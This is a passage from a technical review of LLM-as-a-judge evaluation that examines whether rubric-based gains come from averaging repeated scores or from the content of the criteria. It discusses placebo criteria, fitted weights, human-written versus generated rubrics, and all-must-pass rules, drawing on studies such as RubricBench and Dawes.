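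The researchers looked at every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution. If p is the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high as the correct one, the expected error for the pair is p, which they split into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. If the model ranks a pair wrongly 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09. Averaging more scores usually moves p towards 0 or 1, which removes the variance, but the bias disappears only if p moves towards 0.

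Variance generally fell as compute increased, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error as compute grew further. Their best method was on average 14.3 points less accurate than a perfect judge with the same 128 solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on computer tasks, levelling off about 9 points short of a perfect choice among eight attempts.

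How the money was spent also mattered. Buvanesh and colleagues compared scoring solutions one at a time, scoring similar solutions in pairs, and their own method, SCORPIO, which scores random groups of four together and averages the results over several rounds. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better of the other two methods, and it matched that method's best accuracy for 17% to 41% less money. On coding problems, all three methods had similar best accuracy.

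SCORPIO doesn't use a rubric, so its gains come from using the compute for holistic scoring more effectively. A rubric that beats one-at-a-time holistic scoring with the same compute could still do worse than holistic scoring in groups. The reverse is also possible, because judges can apply a rubric to groups of answers too. Researchers who have several answers to each question should therefore group them the same way for the rubric judge and the holistic judge.

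Larger groups are not always better. In a test with one of the models, groups of eight increased bias on coding problems, possibly because comparing so many solutions at once is harder. A preliminary experiment suggests that some of the remaining bias comes from the choice of judge, since having other models judge the smaller model's solutions, instead of letting it judge its own, could reduce the bias.

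## Arbitrary, shuffled and mismatched criteria

When a rubric beats a holistic judge with the same budget, the gain may come from asking eight differently worded questions, whatever they are about. Researchers can test this with placebo criteria, which leave out the content that bears on quality but keep the same length, answer format and number of calls. If accuracy stays the same, that content did not produce the gain.

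There are several ways to remove the content from the criteria, and they remove different things. The examples below use the question about ATP in muscle contraction.

| Control | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant criteria | "Does the answer have an even number of sentences?" | any link between the criteria and quality |
| Criteria borrowed from another item | "Does the answer say that chlorophyll absorbs light?" | the match between the criteria and the question |
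| Paraphrases of one holistic question | "How good is this answer?" and "How well does this answer the question?" | the division into separate qualities |
| Generic criteria | "Is the answer accurate?" and "Is it complete?" | details specific to the question |
| Randomly deleted criteria | the ATP rubric without the line on actin and myosin | part of the content, and one of the scores |

Criteria borrowed from another question resemble the real ones most closely, because the same people wrote them in the same style. But nearly every answer about muscles will fail every criterion about photosynthesis, so the answers tie at zero. If ties count as errors, even a poor rubric would beat this control. Borrowing from a closely related question or using a graded scale reduces this problem.

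Paraphrases are a stricter control than identical repeats because they also average out the effects of wording. In the earlier worked example, the shared error had a variance of 0.36. Suppose 0.16 of that comes from the wording of the holistic question, which might lead the judge to favor longer answers. Eight identical repeats don't reduce the 0.16 and give 75.2% accuracy. Eight paraphrases with independent wording effects reduce it to 0.02 and give 78.5%. A rubric that reached 79.1% would beat the repeats by 3.9 points, but varied wording could account for 3.3 of those points.

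Generic criteria still describe quality, so comparing them with question-specific criteria measures what the question-specific detail adds, not what criteria add in general. Deleting criteria reduces the number of scores, so a fair test would replace each deleted criterion with a repeat of one that remains. Deletion also works better when each criterion is scored in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that a verdict in a joint call can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt.

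### Shuffled names and fitted weights

Shuffling the names of the criteria after the judge has scored them usually fails as a placebo test because it leaves the overall score unchanged. Suppose an answer gets 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 1 for clarity. Its mean is 3, and swapping the accuracy and clarity labels doesn't change that. Shuffling also doesn't change the result under any other rule that treats all criteria alike, such as requiring an answer to pass every check.

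The swap matters only if the criteria have different weights. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 for clarity, the original total is 4.0 and the swapped total is 2.0. If researchers fitted those weights to human scores and the totals become less accurate after the swap, this shows that the weights reflected which criteria people care about.

*HD-EVAL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early study with GPT-4 as the judge, compared fitted weights with a plain average. GPT-4 broke each task into up to three layers of increasingly specific criteria and gave a score for each one. A formula fitted to human scores for half of the data then combined GPT-4's scores. The table shows the correlation (Pearson's r) with human scores on the other half. The single-score judge gave one score for each quality that people had rated, such as coherence.

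| Texts | Single GPT-4 score | Plain average of criteria | Linear regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.617 |
| Conversations | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.616 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.436 | 0.406 | 0.512 | 0.510 |

The plain average was slightly better than the single score on two sets of texts and worse on the third. Most of the improvement on summaries and data-based sentences came from the human scores used in fitting, which the single-score judge did not have. Reporting only the last column would make all of that improvement appear to come from the criteria. The experiment also did not include repeated holistic scoring, so even the plain average's small gains could come from averaging rather than from the criteria.

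Linear regression did no better than equal weights on conversations. When it was fitted to human scores for only a quarter of the data, its correlation fell to 0.495, below even the single score's correlation.

Decision researchers had seen this pattern long before. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) reviewed studies that predicted outcomes from several measurements, such as test scores and college grades. Some formulas used weights fitted to past outcomes, and others used equal weights or random weights, with 10,000 random draws per data set. These are the correlations between the formulas' predictions and the actual outcomes.

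| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat fitted weights in two of the three cases, and random weights did at least as well as the people. Dawes explains this by arguing that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information.

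Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same measurements tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93. A judge's criterion scores usually correlate with one another, so changing their weights may rarely change which answer wins.

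Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in small samples. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 observations per measurement to beat equal weights. For eight criteria, that means 120 to 160 human-scored answers.

None of this implies that arbitrary criteria would work as well as real ones. Dawes used only measurements that experts had chosen as relevant, put them on a common scale, and gave them random weights with the right signs. So if shuffling fitted weights doesn't reduce accuracy, the weights may be unimportant while the criteria are essential.

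### Why arbitrary criteria are an impure placebo

An irrelevant criterion may not be a true placebo, because its scores may still reflect an answer's overall quality. Judges show a halo effect, in which their overall impression of an answer influences their ratings on specific criteria, so a judge asked to rate "elegance" may just report how good it thinks the answer is. Scoring eight such criteria would then amount to scoring overall quality eight times. Alternatively, the judge may answer the irrelevant question literally, which adds only noise, or the question may favor the worse answer.

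Suppose eight real criteria reach 79.1% accuracy in the error model. The table varies only how much of the true 0.5-point gap gets into the placebo scores. The placebo's shared error and noise are the same as for repeated holistic scoring.

| Placebo scores reflect | Placebo accuracy | Apparent gain from real criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's full overall impression | 75.2% | 3.9 points |
| Half of the true gap | 63.3% | 15.8 points |
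| Nothing about quality | 50.0% | 29.1 points |
| A 0.25-point preference for the worse answer | 36.7% | 42.4 points |

The real criteria are equally good in every row. In the last three rows, the placebo does worse than a single holistic call (64.5%), so most of the real criteria's apparent gain over the placebo arises because the placebo keeps the judge from assessing quality. A placebo result is therefore hard to interpret without repeated holistic scoring for comparison. If the placebo does much worse than the repeats, the real criteria's lead over the repeats is the safer estimate of what their content adds.

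Criteria that don't match the task can make a grader fail correct work. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade security reports on simulated cloud systems with planted weaknesses. A report passed only if it met every check. With six hand-written checks, 95.8% of the correct reports passed, but with twelve checks written by a model, 4.2% did. Nearly all the model-written checks that correct reports failed required things outside the task, such as advice to disable anonymous access.

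The judge passed every correct report when it gave a single free-form verdict, so it wasn't just repeating its overall impression when it scored these criteria. The halo effect probably influences vague criteria more than concrete ones like these. A placebo made of vague qualities could perform close to repeated holistic scoring, while one made of checkable facts could perform far below it.

The damage also depends on how the verdicts are combined. With another set of generated checks, allowing one "no" per report raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, even though the verdicts stayed the same. Averaging can reduce the damage further when the aim is to compare answers, because a check that every report fails lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change the ranking.

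A test set made up mostly of flawed reports can make a bad rubric look accurate. Before the rule change, those generated checks caught 98.6% of flawed reports. Asgari and colleagues point out that the checks' accuracy is 89% when 90% of the reports in the test set are flawed, but only 52% when half are. A placebo rubric that rejects nearly every report would look just as accurate on the first test set.

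In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the better response in each pair was always concise. Rubric-based accuracy generally fell when the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, most sharply on chat and safety questions. A placebo criterion about formatting or level of detail could therefore also push a judge towards the worse response.

Even with real criteria, part of a score can come from the numbers in the prompt. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their descriptions, so that the best level might become 1 instead of 5. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversed scores, once converted back, never agreed with the original scores better than those from a plain rerun did. A judge that follows only the descriptions should usually agree equally well in both cases.

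### Wrong examples and swapped questions

No published experiment seems to compare a judge's accuracy when given irrelevant or mismatched criteria with its accuracy when given real ones, at the same number of calls. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judging without a rubric, with a rubric the judge writes and with a human-written one, but it doesn't include a placebo rubric. The closest experiments make similar changes.

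*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), the first version of the Lail and Markham paper, tested mismatched examples rather than mismatched criteria. It added an already scored example to GPT-5.4's holistic prompt, either from the same category as the question or, as a control, from a different one.

| Added to the prompt | One call | Eight calls |
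|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good example, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad example, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Example from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

With one call, the example from another category raised accuracy by 0.7 points, exactly as much as the good example from the right category. This gain may be noise, since each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, but Lail suggests that it comes from a longer prompt and a reference point for the scale. With eight calls, none of the examples changed accuracy by more than half a point.

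The comparison is more useful for checking whether the one-sentence criterion helped only by adding text. Examples made a single call 40% to 50% more expensive, while the criterion made it about 5% more expensive. Extra text alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the criterion still added 2.1 points with eight calls, though examples are a different kind of text.

In the single-call results for mathematics, however, much of the criterion's gain may not come from telling the judge to check the reasoning. The criterion raised accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2%, but an example from another category, which didn't mention mathematical reasoning, produced more than half that gain, raising accuracy to 68.0%. With only 183 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so the share of the gain due to the instruction is very uncertain.

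Lee and colleagues tested SESSE, the method with many sub-questions, by giving Qwen2-VL-7B questions written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of its own. Qwen2-VL-7B's peak accuracy stayed at 66.3%. They conclude that the judge's ability, rather than the quality of the questions, limits accuracy.

That is plausible for this judge, but both sets of questions were relevant, so the experiment did not compare a real rubric with a placebo. The figures also leave out ties. This judge may also be too weak to use better questions that would help a stronger one.

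### Generic and deleted criteria

Generic criteria have had more testing. Asgari and colleagues compared a free-form verdict with lists of generic checks on two human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries that are consistent or inconsistent with a conversation, and RAGTruth contains responses that are faithful or unfaithful to their sources. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Judge's task | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
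|---|---|---|
| One free-form verdict | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| 3 generic checks | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| 6 generic checks | 80.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 generic checks | 80.2% | 68.1% |

With more checks, the judge caught more bad SummEdits summaries but also rejected more good ones. On RAGTruth, the judge used the longer lists to fail many responses for small inferences that the human annotators had accepted. When it read the same ten RAGTruth checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful responses, compared with 41.2% when any single "no" failed a response. Much of the loss therefore came from that rule, and a study that averaged the verdicts might find no such loss.

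Generic criteria did better as a training signal. In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, using a judge's scores as rewards. The judge gave a holistic score, applied a fixed generic rubric or applied a rubric written for each question. They then tested the trained models on seven benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | All seven benchmarks | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
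|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 49.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 |
| Generic rubric | 51.8 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Question-specific rubric | 52.7 | 54.9 | 52.3 |

The generic rubric produced 2.3 of the 3.2 points gained over the holistic reward, so most of the gain did not need question-specific criteria. The rest came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about length, format, keywords and the like. A generic criterion such as "is this clear?" is a poor substitute for "is this under 200 words?". Without IFEval, the generic rubric scores higher than the question-specific criteria, and it also scored higher on both the medical and the writing benchmark.

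These scores measure the trained models, not the judge's accuracy, and a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better model. Li and colleagues also didn't test a repeated holistic reward, and a finer, less noisy score could help training whatever the criteria are. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, likewise uses a fixed rubric to test whether any gain comes merely from having a rubric.

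In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) randomly removed a few criteria, along with the reasons attached to them, from training data in which most examples had at least seven. They then retrained a reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer. (The paper's text gives the number removed as one to three, but its table is labelled zero to two.) Accuracy started at 95.65% and never changed by more than 0.42 points. The researchers conclude that many of the criteria were redundant.

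Averaging alone would also produce a small change. In the error model, going from eight scores to five lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 73.3%, even if all eight come from repeating one question. Retraining weakens the test further, because the retrained model can learn to recognise good responses without the missing criteria. A stricter test would delete criteria from a judge's rubric without retraining the judge.

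A second experiment in the same paper suggests that a rubric's content can matter a great deal. The untrained model Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks without a rubric. It averaged 79.0% with rubrics from a generator that had learned from ordinary model-written rubrics, and 85.8% when the generator had learned from rubrics based on detailed comparisons of good and bad responses.

However, the better generator reads both responses before it writes the criteria, so it can do part of the judging itself. In one case, the worse response broke off mid-sentence and the generator wrote a rule against exactly that, which left the judge little to decide. Testing the judge with rubrics written for other pairs would show how much of the gain depends on the generator having seen the responses.

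### Reversed criteria

A more drastic change is to reverse a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Qwen2.5-7B judged each response against both the original criterion and the reversed one. Its verdict switched as expected for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's.

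This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test, because the meaning of the criterion changes while the number of calls and the format stay fixed. If the verdict had depended fully on the criterion, it should nearly always have switched. But the judge rated both versions as violated in 82.4% and 64.7% of cases, and both as satisfied in only 0.8% and 3.1%. This suggests a tendency to answer no rather than a general impression of the response.

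Some of those double rejections may be correct. If a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and its reversal requires an incorrect dose, a response that gives no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand for opposite meanings, but two criteria with opposite meanings can both be false.

Another test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. For each criterion, a model wrote one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, so the judge was using the content, though not very well.

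Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. The judge may still have used the responses, because most responses will fail a criterion that requires several rare details, and a classifier can learn to recognise such criteria.

When a judge scores two responses on the same criterion, the criterion's difficulty largely cancels out. A more serious problem is a judge that gives the same verdict whatever the response contains, because the criterion then can't separate good answers from bad. With such a judge, real and arbitrary criteria could produce equally poor results, so comparing them with a weak judge provides little evidence of how much good criteria would help a strong one.

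## Gains and losses that averaging cannot explain

If averaging were the whole explanation, accuracy would depend on how many scores a judge gives and hardly at all on what they measure. Eight good criteria, eight poor ones and eight repeats of a holistic question would be about equally accurate, and none would be less accurate than a single holistic call.

Something besides averaging affects accuracy if accuracy changes a lot when researchers change the criteria but keep their number fixed, or if a rubric is clearly less accurate than one holistic call. Neither test needs a placebo. Averaging may still contribute, because a rubric can gain accuracy from averaging but lose more from bad criteria.

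### Human-written criteria against generated ones

*RubricBench* shows a large effect of the criteria's content. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses to chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety prompts. For each prompt, annotators wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, usually four to six. Judges picked the better response without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the annotators' rubric. The table shows five of the seven judges.

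| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written criteria than with criteria they generated themselves. OpenRubric, the generation method behind these figures, produced about 15 criteria per prompt, more than the human-written rubrics contained, so averaging would predict that the generated rubrics do better.

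The researchers also varied the number of criteria. With generated criteria, Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5% as the number rose from 4 to 32. (The paper uses "rubric" for both a single criterion and a whole list, so the 32 may be lists rather than single criteria.) With randomly chosen human-written criteria, the same judge rose from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight. GPT-4o mini fell from 48.0% to 46.8% with more generated criteria and rose from 64.5% to 72.7% with more human-written ones.

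Each curve on its own is consistent with averaging. Averaging helps little when the scores' errors overlap heavily, which would produce a flat curve like the one for generated criteria. In the error model's worked example, going from two scores to eight added 6.7 points, so averaging could account for much of the 9.9-point rise with human-written criteria. The gap between the curves is a problem for the averaging account, because two human-written criteria beat 32 generated ones by about 18 points.

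The generated criteria often missed important requirements. OpenRubric recovered 47.5% of the human-written criteria, and 72.6% of its own criteria matched none of them, although the strict matching rule counted a vaguer version of a human criterion as a miss. In one example, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria checked whether the response identified the missing rate and asked for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%.

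The effect was largest on the roughly 80 safety pairs. DeepSeek picked the right response 33.8% of the time without a rubric, 31.3% with its own rubric and 95.0% with the human-written one. In a published example from this category, the right response was to refuse, but the generated criteria checked whether the response supplied the explicit details the user wanted.

These results would mean much less if the annotators had tailored their criteria to the winning responses, but according to the paper, they saw only the prompt. Two people each wrote a list independently, a senior reviewer merged the lists, and the rules banned criteria that depended on features of a particular response. The researchers later checked some of the rubrics against held-out responses to make sure that the criteria separated good responses from bad ones. That step could have favored criteria aimed at mistakes that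 models commonly make, including ones that appear in the benchmark, but it is a much weaker kind of leakage than seeing the answers.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose pairs to expose the failures of holistic judging, such as pairs in which the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long or better formatted. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance, so asking them the same question repeatedly would probably have lowered their accuracy further. On ordinary pairs, where a holistic judge already does well, good criteria can help much less.

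The gains from a judge's own rubric are also harder to interpret than those from a human-written one. They range from 2 to 19 points, and most are under 5. The paper describes the judge without a rubric as answering without intermediate reasoning, though the prompt it prints includes an instruction to reason first. If the description is right, some of these gains could come from the judge writing more before it decides.

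Averaging in the strict sense contributes little to any of these figures. The judge marks both responses on every criterion in one call, but then picks the winner itself instead of using a formula. In one published case, it noted that a response failed a required criterion but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

A small test with people suggests that bad criteria make judgments less accurate. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. People can presumably pick the better response more than 61% of the time without a rubric, so the generated rubrics seem to have made the annotators' judgments worse.

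### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Human-written criteria give the judge a person's view of what matters, which it would not otherwise have. Zhang gave every judge the same information and still found that the choice of what the judge had to break into parts had large effects.

Zhang compared four prompts, each using a single call. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

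| What the judge does | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the candidate's claims and checks each against the reference | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judges the candidate as a whole | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Lists the reference's claims and checks whether the candidate covers each | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Does both kinds of listing | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

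Splitting the candidate was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than holistic judging, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. The first range includes a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that ran only the candidate-splitting and holistic prompts. Every design makes one call and returns one verdict, so averaging over calls can't explain the loss or the gain.

The way Zhang built the test probably explains this result. Half of the candidates are exact copies of the reference. The other half contain only the first half of the correct answers, so everything in them is true and the right label is "partially supported". A judge that checks the candidate's claims one by one finds no errors, and the procedure doesn't require it to list what is missing. GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of the incomplete answers correctly when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference.

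Extra computation is harder to rule out, because Zhang matched the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions but not the number of tokens. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more total tokens than holistic judging, but using more tokens did not reliably improve accuracy. Splitting the candidate used 16–19% more tokens than holistic judging and was less accurate. Splitting both texts used about a third more tokens than splitting the reference alone and was 7.5 to 13 points less accurate.

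The order of the output is also evidence against the idea that writing the lists helped the judge reason. The requested format puts the verdict before the lists of claims, so a judge that follows it has already decided before writing them. Some judges may have reasoned before the formatted part of the reply, since many replies contained other text. In a smaller test on 50 ASQA answers, candidate splitting did worse than holistic judging whether Zhang capped the output at 128, 256 or 512 tokens.

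The holistic prompt had one advantage because it mentioned completeness and the candidate-splitting prompt did not. Zhang tried a second version of the candidate-splitting prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". With that version, Opus still scored 78% on those 50 answers, compared with 88% to 94% for three wordings of the holistic prompt. Telling the judge that omissions count apparently helped less than making it list what an answer might omit.

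These results depend on a strict standard of completeness. Splitting the reference tests for almost exactly what the labels measure, so its high accuracy doesn't show that it is the best way to judge facts in general. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and thought nine of the incomplete ASQA answers were good enough to count as supported. One gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered the amendment's passage.

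Under those looser labels, the ranking reversed for every judge. Opus got 54 of the 60 right when it split the candidate, 52 with the holistic prompt and 50 when it split the reference. The gaps are tiny and depend on one person's labels, and nobody verified that Zhang was unaware of the judges' verdicts while labeling. But the results illustrate how the best way to decompose a judgment can change with the definition of a correct label.

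The other two datasets fit this pattern. In TruthfulQA, the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, so checking the candidate's claims should find them. Splitting the candidate was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than holistic judging on this dataset, and the difference was significant for two of the four judges. QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers, and its incomplete candidates are again missing half the list. The holistic prompt was already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting the reference barely improved accuracy, though it used 63–69% more tokens.

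### Requirements that fail correct work

In both of those studies, the judge chose the final verdict itself. In the main experiments by Asgari and colleagues, a fixed rule turned the separate verdicts into a pass or a fail, and the content of the checks had an even larger effect.

On their security reports, described in the previous section, a rubric of six hand-written checks passed nearly every correct report, while one of twelve model-written checks passed almost none. The gap remained when both rubrics had four checks, with the hand-written one passing 95.8% of correct reports and the model-written one 20.8%.

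Revising a single rubric gives an even closer comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted a rubric that averaged 7.7 checks per cloud system and passed 5.6% of correct reports. Opus then revised the checks once after seeing 36 reports with the right verdicts. The new rubric averaged 7.9 checks and passed 81–83% of correct reports, while still catching every flawed report that the draft had caught. On the eight systems that had supplied none of the 36 examples, it passed 75.0% of correct reports. The number of checks barely changed, so the improvement comes almost entirely from their content.

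The paper's headline range, from 2% to 100% of correct reports passed, is less informative. The 2% comes from eight model-written checks, but the 100% comes from a free-form verdict with no checks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the free-form verdict also passed every report that left out a planted weakness.

The way the researchers presented the checks made little difference on this task, as these pass rates for correct reports show.

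| Checks | As a list | As one paragraph | Each scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Changing the judge made little difference either. Three Claude models passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports when using the hand-written list and 0% to 4.2% when using the model-written list. The test has only 24 correct reports, so each one accounts for 4.2 percentage points, and judges from other companies might disagree more.

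### The arithmetic of all-must-pass rules

With the list format, a report failed if the judge answered "no" to any check. Under this rule, unlike with averaging, an extra check can only lower a report's chance of passing.

Suppose a rubric has ten checks and each wrongly fails 5% of correct answers. If those mistakes are independent, a correct answer has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten. Someone reviewing the checks one at a time would miss this problem, because each check passes 95% of correct answers. Averaging the verdicts instead of requiring all ten passes would give correct answers a mean score of 9.5 out of 10.

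Asgari and colleagues found that this kind of multiplication predicts pass rates well. For 12 versions of their rubrics, the product of the individual pass rates, calculated separately for each cloud system, came within 2 points of the share of correct reports that actually passed.

Allowing one failure makes the rule much more lenient. In the ten-check example, the share of correct answers that pass becomes

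0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 91%

The same change raised Opus's unrevised draft to the 69.4% mentioned in the previous section. Three rounds of Opus reviewing and rewording that draft without labels left it at 5.6%.

Allowing one failure also lets more flawed answers through. Suppose a flawed answer fails the one check designed for its flaw 90% of the time, and fails each of the other nine by mistake 5% of the time. Requiring all ten checks to pass catches 94% of the flawed answers, but allowing one failure catches only 34%.

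This can happen with real rubrics. For a cloud storage system that the paper describes in detail, the hand-written checks caught five of the six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one check. If the rule had allowed one failed check, it would have caught only one of the six.

Requiring reports to pass every check can also make a rubric look worse than it would be for ranking answers. Opus rewrote the hand-written checks for the same storage system over four rounds, and none of the three correct reports passed all nine of the resulting checks. Each failed the same three, which required things such as advice on how to fix the problem. The six flawed reports failed between three and seven checks, so counting the checks passed would rank every correct report above four of the flawed ones and level with the other two. This is one system out of 12, but it shows that the verdicts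 can still help separate correct reports from flawed ones when the pass rate is near zero.

The rule matters most when violations are borderline. As the previous section described, ten checks presented as a paragraph passed 75.0% of faithful RAGTruth responses, but only 41.2% passed when the checks were presented as a list. A free-form verdict passed 80.6%, slightly more than the paragraph.

One of the ten checks asked whether the response avoided conclusions that the source did not directly support. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed this check, because answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference. A judge reading a paragraph could still pass an otherwise faithful answer with one such inference, but under the list rule that inference was enough to fail it. On the security task, the model-written checks required things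 that were plainly missing from the reports, which may be why the paragraph format did not help there.

The rule for combining verdicts is therefore a separate cause of gains and losses, alongside averaging, computation and the content of the criteria.

### When one score beats several

A weighted average is less harsh than a rule that every criterion must pass, but it can still perform worse than a single holistic score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, compared ways of prompting a judge to match expert scores.

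Their simplest method asks for one overall score in a single call, using a rubric that describes each score level. For the decomposed version, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the same rubric into sub-criteria, six for school essays and nine for responses to harmful requests. A formula with weights fitted to 85 synthetic examples then combined the sub-criterion scores. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

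| Judge | Essays, one score | Essays, sub-criteria | Harmful requests, one score | Harmful requests, sub-criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

The single score had a lower error than the decomposed judge's combined score in all ten comparisons, though GPT-4.1's two results on essays are practically equal. Averaging should have given the decomposed judge the lower error, since it had six or nine scores to combine.

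Bad criteria are one possible reason. Another, which the researchers suspect, is that the decomposed method fitted the synthetic examples too closely. With the same kind of six-part rubric, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones, but the synthetic essays may have been easier to score.

The error measure could also penalise decomposition for pulling scores towards the middle. The reference score for each response to a harmful request is the sum of three people's yes-or-no votes, so many responses probably score 0 or 3. If a fully compliant response has a reference score of 3 and its nine sub-scores average 2.4, the judge is off by 20% of the scale even if it ranks every response correctly. Much of that error would not affect a correlation.

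The researchers' search for how many sub-criteria to use allows a more direct comparison of number and content. With sub-criteria written by o4-mini, GPT-4.1 mini's error on the synthetic essays was 0.093 for four sub-criteria and 0.086 for sixteen. Across four different rubrics with six sub-criteria each, the error ranged from 0.068 to 0.090. Changing which six sub-criteria the judge used made a bigger difference than quadrupling their number, although 85 essays are too few to rely on gaps this small.

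The study also tested using a separate call for each criterion on two biology benchmarks with expert-written lists of criteria. On the benchmark with written answers, separate calls lowered the error for the three smaller judges but raised it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On the other, where the judges scored AI agents' attempts to order DNA, separate calls raised the error for all five judges.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their main reported improvement, 9 to 25 percentage points, compares it with weaker judge models, so it does not measure the loss from decomposition. They also left out reasoning models, ran everything at temperature 0 and did not test repeated holistic scoring. A team using a current model might find a smaller difference between one score and several.

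Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, also found no consistent benefit from decomposition. For one test, three experts scored 250 responses from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instructions. The table shows how well two judges matched the experts on Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order pairs of items and equals 1 when the orderings agree perfectly.

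| Judge | One overall score | One call per criterion | All criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

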